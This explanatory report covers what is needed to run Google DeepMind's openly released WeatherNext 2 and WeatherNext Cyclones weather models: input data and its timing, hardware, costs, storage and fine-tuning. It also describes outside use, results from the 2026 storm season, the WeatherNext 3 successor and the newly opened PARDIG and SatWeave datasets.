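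An agency could feed in its own analysis or the one from the US government's GFS. The file would have the right shape, but the network was not trained on either source. This could especially affect storm strength, which the network infers from how a cyclone looks in ECMWF's analyses. Another centre's analysis might show the same storm as weaker or broader. An agency should first run the model from both ECMWF's analysis and the substitute on a few dozen past storms and compare the errors. If the errors are similar, running from both analyses would also give a rough idea of how much the starting state affects the forecast.

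### How late the analysis arrives

If a midnight analysis includes observations up to 3 a.m., it can't be ready until some time after that, because ECMWF's supercomputer still has to process them. Alet and colleagues assume that a WeatherNext forecast is available six hours after the time of its analysis, so the analysis has to arrive a little sooner to leave time to run the model.

The six-hour mark matters because hurricane forecasters prepare a new forecast every six hours and can use a model run only if it arrives within six and a half hours of its starting time. The midnight run, for example, has to arrive by 6.30 a.m. to be used in the 6 a.m. forecast. If it is late, forecasters can't use it until the noon forecast, when it is 12 hours old. ECMWF's own ensemble usually misses the deadline, and so would Google's WeatherNext 2 dataset, which is released about seven and a half hours after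 the starting time.

### Starting the tracker and adjusting a late forecast

In live use, the tracker gets a storm's position from TCVitals, short reports that also give the storm's strength and size. Google takes the observed tracks for Weather Lab from the NHC and JTWC versions of these reports.

The positions in TCVitals are less accurate than those in IBTrACS, which agencies review after the season. This should have little effect on the forecast track, because the tracker uses the reported position only to find the storm on the model's own maps. For the same reason, an agency outside the United States could probably enter its own position estimate instead of waiting for a US report.

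According to the paper, some NHC forecasters who were not involved in it asked that future versions stop relying on the Center's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, because they want to make that judgement independently. If the model starts a track because the Center has declared a cyclone, its forecast is not evidence that the Center was right.

TCVitals is also used to adjust a forecast that is already six hours old. Suppose the midnight run put a storm at a certain point at 6 a.m. with winds of 85 knots, but the 6 a.m. report has it 40 km further east with winds of 90 knots. In the simplest form, the forecaster moves the rest of the predicted track 40 km east and adds 5 knots to the predicted winds. This adjustment is usually called "interpolation". An earlier version of the paper called it "earlification", but the name was changed because Referee 3 could not easily find that term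 in the research literature.

The authors' promises to *Nature* did not include this step, and Google's list of the release includes no code for it. Hurricane centres have long made such adjustments to other models and could probably adapt their own programs. Reproducing the paper's adjusted results would be harder, because small choices, such as how long to keep adding those 5 knots, would change the errors.

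### What ECMWF gives away and what it charges for

The training data is free. Anyone can get ERA5 from ECMWF or WeatherBench 2, and IBTrACS from NOAA. WeatherBench 2 also has past HRES-fc0 snapshots, but its copy may not cover all the years a user needs. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* partly credits the rapid progress of AI forecasting to high-quality, openly accessible data.

Live data used to be the expensive part, but in October 2025 ECMWF put its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under CC BY 4.0, the same licence as WeatherNext's weights. ECMWF no longer charges for the information, but it still charges for delivering the full catalogue, including data at the original 9 km resolution. On the model pages, kashif reproduces a notice that ECMWF's open data is under CC BY 4.0. The notice dates from 2023, before this change, so it can't be relied on for what the open data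 now includes.

WeatherNext uses a 0.25° grid, so it does not need the 9 km data. ECMWF offers a selection of its forecasts for free on that grid, with the six upper-air variables on all 13 levels. The files give the height of each pressure level in metres, which a user has to multiply by 9.80665 to get geopotential. They also include the 2-metre temperature, 10-metre wind and sea-level pressure.

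Before building a live system, an agency should also check that sea surface temperature and, for WeatherNext 2, 100-metre winds are available as inputs. The free files have included skin temperature, which is the temperature of the surface. It is close to sea surface temperature over open water, but the network did not train on it.

Other public sources can be less complete. Alet and colleagues compared their model with ECMWF's ensemble using TIGGE, a public archive of ensemble forecasts. TIGGE had only eight of the pressure levels they needed and no vertical velocity, so its files would not be enough to start a forecast, though they would be enough to score one.

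An agency without an ECMWF contract can therefore run WeatherNext live without paying for its main weather inputs. The main disadvantage is that ECMWF has traditionally released the free files about an hour after the paid ones, and the schedule Alet and colleagues assume leaves only half an hour to spare. An agency that relies on the free files could miss the cut-off for each cyclone forecast and have to use a 12-hour-old run instead of a six-hour-old one. It would then lose about six hours of the model's roughly one-day advantage. An extra hour hardly matters for a general forecast of next week's weather.

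Faster delivery may be worth paying for if an agency issues cyclone warnings, especially if technical support is included. National weather services in ECMWF's member states already receive its data. An agency elsewhere could use the free files for a trial season, record when they arrive, and then decide whether faster delivery is worth the cost.

Anyone who publishes forecasts made from ECMWF's open data should credit ECMWF and say that they have modified the data, separately from any credit to Google DeepMind for the model. Google also can't guarantee the supply of ECMWF data. If the files stop arriving, a user who has the weights, the code and a working chip will still need another centre's analysis to start a current forecast. Some newer AI systems, such as FuXi Weather, work more directly from observations, but the released WeatherNext models cannot.

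## The hardware, time and storage needed

Besides the weights and the latest analyses, a user needs a machine with enough memory to run the network. Mini runs in a free online notebook. The full-size models need about 50 GB of memory for each ensemble member, so they require a large data-centre chip or run slowly on an ordinary computer.

| Hardware | Memory | Mini | Full-size models |
|---|---|---|---|
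| Nvidia P100, a GPU from 2016 | 16 GB | Runs | Too small |
| One TPU v5e | 16 GB | Runs, in the free Colab notebook | Too small |
| One TPU v4 | 32 GB | 20–25 seconds per member | Too small |
| Nvidia H100, or the larger A100 | 80 GB | Runs | One member fits |
| One TPU v5p | 95 GB | Runs | About 1 minute per member |
| Computer without an AI chip | 64 GB | Runs | About 96 minutes per member |

The times are for a 15-day forecast. The table includes the P100 because, according to kashif, the original release notes list it as sufficient for Mini.

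### Why the full-size models need 50 GB

The 183.8 million weights of one full-size network take up only about 735 MB of this memory, at four bytes each. Intermediate results take up far more. The network holds 768 values for each of about a million grid points, and one set of these values takes 3.2 GB. A set for the 3.1 million connections that carry information back to the grid would take another 9.5 GB, and the program needs several sets at once.

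The 50 GB figure comes from a third-party conversion of WeatherNext Cyclones on Hugging Face, so Google's own code may need more or less. It is still sensible to plan with, since Google's hosted service gives each member its own 80 GB GPU. A TPU v5p has 95 GB, according to G2's marketplace listing *Cloud TPU v5p*. Any of these chips can hold one member, but probably not two.

A user with one chip can make a large ensemble by running the members one after another. This gives the same results as running them in parallel, and memory use stays at about 50 GB. In the Hugging Face instructions, each member has its own seed, a number that fixes its random draws, so if a long run stops after member 400, the user can restart at member 401 without changing the rest of the ensemble. The user can also load the four networks one at a time.

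Mini has a sixteenth as many grid points and a narrower network, so by the same arithmetic each ensemble member should need only 2 or 3 GB. Most chips can run all the members of a small Mini ensemble at once.

### Running the models on a GPU

Google DeepMind wrote its code mainly for TPUs. GenCast's standard attention routine worked only on TPUs, so users had to replace it to run the model on a GPU. The new network is very similar to GenCast's, so its code may need an equivalent change.

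The place to check the hardware, time and storage requirements is the WeatherNext 2 README, where Google keeps the installation instructions. An August 2026 index of the repository still describes only GenCast. GenCast is a smaller network that makes forecasts in a different way, so its settings and memory figures may not apply to the new models.

The conversions on Hugging Face avoid the problem because they use a software library that runs on GPUs and ordinary processors. But the standard version of that library did not include WeatherNext 2 when kashif wrote the instructions, so users have to install a development version. An agency that wants a stable live system may prefer Google's code on a TPU, the combination Google DeepMind uses.

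### One minute per forecast, on the right chip

Alet and colleagues report that a full-size network takes about a minute to make one 15-day forecast on a TPU v5p, or about one second for each six-hour step. On an ordinary processor, a single step of the Hugging Face conversion took 96 seconds, so all 60 steps would take 96 minutes. This is slow but usable for a student studying one past storm. A 50-member ensemble would take more than three days, by which time much of the forecast would be out of date.

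A public demo, Hugging Face's *Weather Model Comparison*, also runs WeatherNext 2 on an ordinary processor, because the model needs more memory than the demo's standard GPU allowance. Its notes list the same 96 seconds and 50 GB. Because the figures match exactly, the demo's developer probably copied them from the conversion's page, so they are weak evidence that other machines will perform the same way.

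Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that WeatherNext could generate a 15-day forecast "in less than a minute on a TPU". That time is for the full-size model on a v5p and does not apply to the free Colab notebook. According to Google DeepMind, the notebook can run Mini on a single TPU. Colab's free TPU is a v5e, which has about a sixth of the v5p's memory.

Alet and colleagues measured Mini's published time of 20 to 25 seconds on a TPU v4, not the free notebook's v5e. The v5e's peak speed is about 70% of the v4's, so about half a minute per member is a reasonable guess for the notebook. Free Colab sessions also have time limits and can end without warning, so they suit a demonstration or a small ensemble better than a forecast needed every six hours.

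The first run on any machine takes longer. Building the mesh takes a few minutes for the full-size conversion and a few seconds for Mini. Google's code also has to be compiled into instructions for the particular chip. The one-minute figure probably leaves this out, so a live system should keep the program loaded between forecasts or allow for the delay.

### How Google makes 1,000 members

Google's live system first makes 64 forecast members in parallel, one on each of 64 TPUs, and takes the 50-member ensemble from these. It then makes another 960 on 256 TPUs and selects 1,000 from all 1,024.

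At a minute per member, the extra 960 members should take about four minutes, because each chip makes at most four. But the researchers told *Nature* that the 1,000-member ensemble took about 20 minutes, and they did not explain the difference. Loading the networks, tracking storms in every member and saving the results could add time. An agency planning its own system should therefore measure the whole process, from the arrival of the analysis to the finished storm tracks.

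A smaller system can do the same work more slowly. An agency with half an hour to run the model needs at least two v5p chips for 50 members and 34 for 1,000, not counting this extra work. With one chip, a 1,000-member forecast would take almost 17 hours, and the next two analyses would arrive before it finished.

### What a forecast costs

Google rents TPUs by the hour. Its cheaper option, flex-start, gives users chips when they become available. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed a v5p TPU at $2.10 an hour under flex-start in September 2026. The ordinary price started at $4.20 in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. Google had scheduled a change to its flex-start prices for November, so the current rate may differ.

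| Members | Time on one v5p | Cost at $2.10 an hour | Cost at $4.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 3.5 cents | 7 cents |
| 50 | 50 minutes | $1.75 | $3.50 |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | $35 | $70 |

Using more chips shortens the wait without changing the cost much, as long as the chips stay busy. The table covers only the time the network is running. If a 1,000-member forecast occupies 256 chips for 20 minutes, as in Google's system, it uses about 85 chip-hours and costs about $180 at the lower price. The efficiency of the surrounding software can therefore affect the cost more than the price plan does.

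Even at the higher price, running a 50-member ensemble four times a day through the six-month Atlantic hurricane season would cost about $2,600. With 1,000 members, the same schedule would cost at least $51,000, but few agencies would need that many members on a quiet day. Running 1,000 members only on the ten days when a storm threatens would cost about $2,800.

Flex-start is a poor fit for urgent warnings because a chip that becomes available an hour late could make the forecast miss the deadline for the next storm advisory. Google Cloud's *About GPU, TPU, and H4D consumption with flex-start provisioning mode* also lists only one zone for the v5p, in the eastern United States. An agency in Fiji could still use it, since the input files are small, but it would probably want to run the tracker in that zone too and download only the results.

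An agency can avoid the wait by reserving a chip. With a three-year commitment, Google Cloud charged $1.89 an hour for a v5p, or about $45 a day whether or not the agency used it. Four 50-member forecasts a day take 3 hours and 20 minutes of chip time, which costs $14 at the ordinary price. A reserved chip would therefore be idle for most of the day, but an agency might accept that to be certain a chip is available when it needs one.

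Google Cloud's flex-start price was $4.79 an hour for a machine with one H100 and $2.40 for one with an 80 GB A100. The H100 would be cheaper than a v5p only if it ran the model more than twice as fast. Its speed on the released code depends on the attention routine, so it is worth timing a few members before renting many H100s. An agency that already owns suitable GPUs has little reason to rent TPUs.

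Mini costs little to run. At half a minute per member on a v5e, which was priced at $0.60 an hour, 1,000 members would cost about $5. That makes Mini attractive for experiments, though its forecasts are less accurate.

### Storing the forecasts

A full forecast takes up much more space than the model that made it. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts 84 weather fields at each of 60 steps, on a grid of 721 × 1,440 points. At four bytes per value, one member comes to:

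84 × 60 × 721 × 1,440 × 4 bytes ≈ 21 GB

The 16 cyclone maps would add another 4 GB. WeatherNext 2's two extra wind fields add only about 0.5 GB.

| What the user keeps | 1 member | 50 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 84 fields for the whole globe | 21 GB | 1 TB | 21 TB |
| The six surface fields for the whole globe | 1.5 GB | 75 GB | 1.5 TB |
| All 84 fields for a region 40° wide and 30° tall | 0.4 GB | 20 GB | 390 GB |
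| All 84 fields from Mini | 1.3 GB | 66 GB | 1.3 TB |
| One storm's track, strength and size | 5 KB | 240 KB | 5 MB |

These are uncompressed sizes. Google compresses the files from its hosted service, and a user could also halve the space by storing each value in two bytes, with some loss of precision.

Keeping only the storm tracks saves the most storage. Each step takes about 20 numbers, or 80 bytes, to record the time, position, wind speed, pressure and wind extent, which adds up to about 5 KB per member over 15 days. A 1,000-member forecast of one storm would take about 5 MB, while the full maps would fill several large hard drives. The tracker has to read the cyclone maps before the program deletes them, so it is simplest to track each member as soon as it finishes.

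Storm tracks are not enough for a flood forecaster, who needs rainfall, or an electricity company, which needs winds far from the storm's centre. For them, the program can keep running totals as members finish and save only the average and spread of each field. For all 84 fields, that takes about 42 GB whether the ensemble has 50 members or 1,000. The program can also keep a running count of how many members exceed a chosen wind speed, but a user who later wants a different threshold would need the original members.

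Making those members again can be cheaper than keeping them. Cloud storage typically costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so storing one full member costs about 42 cents a month. Running it again on a v5p costs 3.5 to 7 cents. A research group could therefore save the input files, the seeds and the exact software version, and recreate any member it needs. It should use the same type of chip, because tiny rounding differences, like small errors in the starting weather, can grow over a 15-day forecast.

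### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Training takes far more computing than running the finished model. Alet and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the method that each of the four networks took about three days and 490 TPU-days to train, using a mixture of v5p and v6e chips. WeatherNext Cyclones took 560 TPU-days per network, and the added training on storm records may explain some of the increase.

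At $2.10 per TPU-hour, the 560 TPU-days needed to train one network would cost about $28,000, and training all four would cost about $113,000. These figures exclude staff, data storage, failed runs and the experiments that led to the final design. The computing used to train one network could instead produce more than 800,000 forecast members, enough for four 50-member ensembles a day for 11 years.

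Fine-tuning, which trains the published weights further, should take less computing than training from scratch. Alet and colleagues give no separate figure for it, but their training schedule allows a rough estimate. The last stage is a good guide because a team would repeat it to add another year of analyses and storm records. It has 8,000 updates on one-step forecasts, 4,000 on two-step forecasts, and 1,000 each on forecasts of three to eight steps. Counting every step, that is equivalent to 49,000 single-step updates.

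The three stages before the last one also use the 0.25° grid and total 57,000 single-step updates. The first two stages have many more updates, but on the 1° grid, where each update takes much less computing. The last stage therefore probably accounts for no more than about half the total computing. Repeating it would take up to 280 TPU-days per network.

| Task | Computing on v5p chips | Cost at $2.10 an hour |
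|---|---|---|
| One 15-day forecast | 1 chip-minute | 3.5 cents |
| 1,000 forecasts | 17–85 chip-hours | $35–$180 |
| Retraining only the cyclone outputs of one network | Up to about 30 TPU-days (estimate) | Up to $1,500 |
| Repeating the last training stage for one network | Up to about 280 TPU-days (estimate) | Up to $14,000 |
| Training one network from scratch | 560 TPU-days | $28,000 |
| Training all four from scratch | 2,240 TPU-days | $113,000 |

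The estimate for the cyclone outputs is based on the 5,000 updates of the fourth stage. Retraining only these outputs could suit an agency that trusts the general weather forecast but finds the predicted storm strengths too low in its region. However, the original training later adjusted the whole network, so retraining the outputs alone might not be enough.

A small team can use fewer chips and wait longer. On eight v5p chips, 280 TPU-days would take five weeks. A flex-start rental lasts at most seven days, so the training program would have to save its progress and resume on new chips. Training also needs more memory than running the model, because it has to keep many intermediate results to calculate how to change each weight. In the last stage, it does this across as many as eight forecast steps. A chip that can easily run the model may not have enough memory to train it without further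 changes to the code.

A training program is cheaper to test on Mini than on the full-size model. Alet and colleagues don't say how much computing Mini's training took, but it has a sixteenth of the grid points and less than a third of the weights, so each update should take only a small fraction of the computing the full-size model needs. A team could find most of its programming mistakes on Mini before paying for the larger chips.

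## September to December 2026: use by outsiders and what Google kept or opened next

By early December 2026, outsiders had published little work based on the released weights. Developers had converted the models for other software, and one research group had tested WeatherNext Cyclones on a season of typhoons. No weather agency appears to have said publicly that it runs the released weights, and nobody seems to have shared a fine-tuned version. Four months is a short time for either, and an agency would normally test a new model for a full storm season first.

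Google announced a successor, WeatherNext 3, on 3 September and did not release its weights. On 13 November it opened two of the datasets behind the new model.

### What outsiders did with the weights

In mid-August, the maintainers of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had not yet accepted kashif's conversion on Hugging Face (proposed change 47874). Whether they have since accepted it matters to new users, because users of an unofficial copy depend on one person to keep it working. A second outside version, Hugging Face's *WeatherNext2 · FGN*, appeared the same month.

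The typhoon test is more informative. In *TC-Next*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran WeatherNext Cyclones on 29 storms from the 2025 season in the western Pacific, which the *Nature* paper's 2025 test did not cover. They almost certainly used the released weights. They needed the model's full weather maps, which Google's datasets do not include for WeatherNext Cyclones, and their four ensemble members match the four networks in the release.

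When the model's own tracker started from live storm reports, its average error 24 hours ahead was 60 km in position and 9.5 knots in wind speed. These errors are for individual ensemble members, not the ensemble average.

The researchers mainly wanted to test their own small network, TC-Next, as a replacement for that tracker. TC-Next takes ordinary weather maps from a forecast, adds recent infrared images of the storm, and predicts track and strength up to 24 hours ahead. They trained it on GraphCast's forecasts and applied it to WeatherNext Cyclones without retraining. Starting from the same live reports, TC-Next had an average wind-speed error of 3.9 to 7.3 knots, depending on how far ahead it forecast, compared with 8.0 to 9.5 knots for the built-in tracker. The two predicted track about equally well.

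Some of that improvement comes from giving TC-Next the storm's current wind speed, which WeatherNext Cyclones cannot take in. The comparison also leaves out the usual correction for the latest observed strength, which would probably make the gap much smaller, especially in the first few hours.

Even so, TC-Next shows what a small group can do with the release. It has 3.6 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as one full-size WeatherNext network, and took about 65 minutes to train on a small set of TPUs. The test covered roughly 600 starting times, each with four ensemble members run for four six-hour steps. That is fewer than 10,000 passes through WeatherNext Cyclones, or about three hours on one TPU v5p.

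The results also point to a weakness in Google DeepMind's tracker. In forecasts only six hours ahead, it marked the storm as over in 57 of 867 cases in which the official record still listed one. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the scores for both methods. Many were probably weak or fading storms, but those can still cause floods. An agency that needs to follow them could try lowering the tracker's 0.3 threshold for accepting a storm.

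Other researchers have used Google's ready-made forecasts instead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of AI models on tropical cyclones, ran GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 but took WeatherNext 2's forecasts from Google's archive. The archive is a sensible choice for past storms because using it requires no AI chip or input data.

The same study shows that WeatherNext has an open competitor from Nvidia, with weights licensed under Apache 2.0. Nvidia's model takes about a minute to produce each ensemble member on an H200 GPU.

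### Results from the 2026 storm season

Much more evidence is available about Google's own live forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported figures compiled by James Franklin for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. GDMI, the Hurricane Center's processed version of Google's forecasts, had the lowest track error of any publicly available model in the comparison. Its five-day error was up to 30% lower than that of the Center's official forecast.

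GDMI predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecast but less well than HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. Those results provide little evidence of how well it predicts Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of the season did not form until October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR).

Lowry also noted that as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, Google's track forecast at first jumped between runs far more than the official one, although its average error was the lowest. The Center's forecasters deliberately smooth out such jumps. An agency running the released model would have to do this itself, for example by waiting for a second run to confirm a sudden shift.

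The late Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models had first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. It found that, three days ahead, Google's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it a day or more too late.

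HurriLab found that all the current versions of Google's model nearly tied for first place in forecasting the hurricane's track. If these included both WeatherNext 3 and the older cyclone model, as seems likely, the older one was about as good for this storm. But one hurricane isn't enough to show which is better. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, and Franklin both co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so neither set of figures comes from a complete outsider.

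None of these results directly tests the downloadable files, and an agency's own runs could do worse with a different set-up.

### WeatherNext 3

WeatherNext 2 can start a new forecast only every six hours, when ECMWF produces a new analysis. WeatherNext 3 also uses images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, so it starts a new forecast every hour.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast made at 2 p.m. UTC. The latest ECMWF analysis available is for 6 a.m., so the model uses the short forecast for 8 a.m. that ECMWF made from that analysis. It also takes in hourly satellite images up to 1 p.m., which show where clouds have formed since the analysis. This is most useful for fast-changing weather such as rain.

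| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New forecasts | Every 6 hours | Every hour |
| Range | 15 days | 15 days for four runs a day, 48 hours for the rest |
| Temperature and humidity near the ground | 0.25° grid | 0.05° grid (about 5 km) |
| Other surface variables | 0.25° grid | 0.1° grid (about 11 km) |
| Upper-air variables | 0.25° grid | 0.25° grid, in the four main runs only |
| Transformer | 24 layers, width 768 | 32 layers, width 1,024 |
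| Separately trained networks | 4 | 2 |
| Weights | Public | Not public |

WeatherNext 3 gets its finest grid from training on readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. It also forecasts cloud cover and sunlight, which solar farms need, and has two extra rainfall forecasts trained on satellite-based estimates.

Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports the largest gain in rainfall. Scores for short-range rain forecasts improved by up to 60% when checked against IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimate, but by only up to 10% against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 was trained on IMERG, so the 60% figure partly reflects how well the model reproduces that dataset. The gauge result is more useful for judging forecasts of how much rain will fall in a particular town.

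Google has published a detailed paper on WeatherNext 3 but has not released its code or weights. In late November, Google still listed only GraphCast, GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 and its variants as open models. The public gets WeatherNext 3's forecasts through Search, Maps, the Gemini assistant and Weather Lab. Businesses and researchers can apply for access to the forecast data in BigQuery, Earth Engine or Cloud Storage.

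Google applies the same terms to this data as to WeatherNext 2 data, with restrictions that lift after an hour. The model predicts cyclone tracks, but Google's list of variables for the dataset doesn't include them, so users still have to get them from Weather Lab.

### Where this leaves the models opened in August

WeatherNext 2 was Google's main weather model for only four weeks after its open-source release. The live version of WeatherNext 3 was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, so Google was probably well into preparing it when WeatherNext 2 was opened. Google now recommends WeatherNext 3 for new projects that use its forecast data, and keeps WeatherNext 2's data available for existing users. It still recommends WeatherNext 2 for people who run a model themselves.

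The August models therefore remain the newest WeatherNext models that anyone can download, modify and keep. Rasp and colleagues report that the successor is substantially more accurate for both general weather and cyclones. The August models' training data for surface weather also came only from analyses. Google's *Benefits and limitations* warns that analyses carry their own biases and that forecasts from models trained on them may need correcting to match local measurements. Users of the released models would have to make that correction themselves.

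A less obvious problem is that anyone running the released networks live now feeds them analyses from a system absent from their training data. ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system on 12 May 2026, and the networks were trained only on analyses made before the end of 2024. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on data from the upgraded system, including trial data from January onwards, but has not announced an update to the open weights.

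The effect may be small, since Google's live cyclone forecasts did well after the upgrade, though Google may have updated the model behind them. An agency can check by running the released model on dates before and after 12 May and comparing the errors. If the errors are larger after that date, it could repeat the last stage of training with newer data.

WeatherNext 3 would also be harder to run if Google released it. Its transformer has about 2.4 times as many parameters, and its finer surface grid has more than six times as many points. Rasp and colleagues had to split the model across chips to train it. An agency that can barely fit WeatherNext Cyclones on one 80 GB GPU might need several for WeatherNext 3.

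### PARDIG and SatWeave

The two datasets that Google opened in November, announced in Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026), cover rainfall and satellite images.

*PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much rain or snow fell everywhere on Earth. The best satellite measurements come from a radar on the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) Core Observatory, but it scans a strip only about 245 km wide and returns to most places once every few days. Shalev, Rasp and colleagues trained a network to predict the radar's readings from ECMWF weather data and satellite images, which cover the globe continuously. They then used the network to fill in the places and times the radar missed.

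The main dataset starts in 2016 and has a map every 15 minutes on a 0.1° grid. Its live feed runs two to eight hours behind, so it shows recent rain and does not forecast it. A second version extends the record back to 1999. Both are under CC BY 4.0. At four bytes per value, a day of the main dataset takes about 2.5 GB before compression.

PARDIG matched ground radar in the United States, Europe and Japan better than IMERG, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational forecasts, and the result was similar at more than 36,000 weather stations. This is a strong test because the network was not trained on any of these ground measurements. Its estimates are least certain near the poles, because the satellite radar covers only latitudes up to about 67° north and south.

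SatWeave combines images from five geostationary satellites into one global picture with 17 channels, from visible light to infrared. PARDIG uses SatWeave data from 2016 onwards. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, SatWeave has an archive and a live stream that updates every hour. Google DeepMind calls it open, but a business should check the exact terms because the images come from American, European and Japanese satellites.

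Neither dataset can directly improve forecasts from the August models, which have no input for satellite images or rainfall and would need new training to use either. An agency could, however, use PARDIG straight away to check the models' rain forecasts in countries without radar. A developer could also use it as a better training target for rainfall than ERA5, which the released models learned from. Shalev and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 forecast rain more accurately when trained on PARDIG than on IMERG or analyses.

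With the two new datasets, a well-funded group could assemble most of what it needs to train something like WeatherNext 3:

| Ingredient | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, from SatWeave |
| Rainfall estimates | Yes, from PARDIG and IMERG |
| Past weather from 1959 | Yes, from ERA5 |
| Cyclone records | Yes, from IBTrACS |
| Station, ship and buoy readings | Largely, from public archives |
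| ECMWF surface data on a 0.1° grid | Openly licensed, but ECMWF charges for delivery of its full live data |
| Description of the network and its training | Yes, in the paper |
| Code and weights of WeatherNext 3 | No |
| Network that produces PARDIG | Not on Google's list of open models |

The group would have to write the program and pay for the training. It also could not produce its own PARDIG maps without building a similar network, so it would depend on Google to continue the live feed. The archive is safer, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it under CC BY 4.0.

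### The four routes compared

In December 2026, a user who wants more than the weather in Google's consumer products has four options.

| | Released weights | Forecast data | Hosted model runs | Weather Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
| Control over inputs | Full | None | Starting data, number of members, length and choice of network | None |
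| Permitted use | Any, with credit when sharing the files | Internal use of live data, with limits on publishing; almost any use after one hour | No competing or similar models | Live tracks under the live-data terms |
| Cost | Free files; about 3.5 to 7 cents of chip time per forecast member | No charge for WeatherNext 2 data so far; cloud processing can cost extra | GPU time and storage, plus prices given after approval | Free |
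| Approval from Google | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skills needed | Python, cloud computing and preparing weather data | Database queries or Python | Running notebooks and managing a cloud project | Reading forecast maps |

Most businesses will benefit most from the forecast data. For instance, a solar farm operator can get hourly sunlight forecasts from the newest model without running the model, and the limits on publishing hardly matter if the company uses the forecasts only internally.

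Researchers gain most from the weights. They can change the starting weather, generate thousands of ensemble members, replace the tracker or retrain the network, and publish what they make. The weights are also the best option for companies that want to sell live forecast maps or are in countries that Google's live-data terms exclude.

Hosted runs have a narrower use now that anyone can download WeatherNext 2. They still suit an agency that wants hourly output, or one that wants to start the model from its own analysis but has nobody to install and maintain the software.

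Weather Lab is the quickest way for a small forecasting office to see Google's latest predicted tracks when a cyclone is approaching. A larger agency could also run its own copy of WeatherNext Cyclones, which would keep working if Google changed or closed the website.
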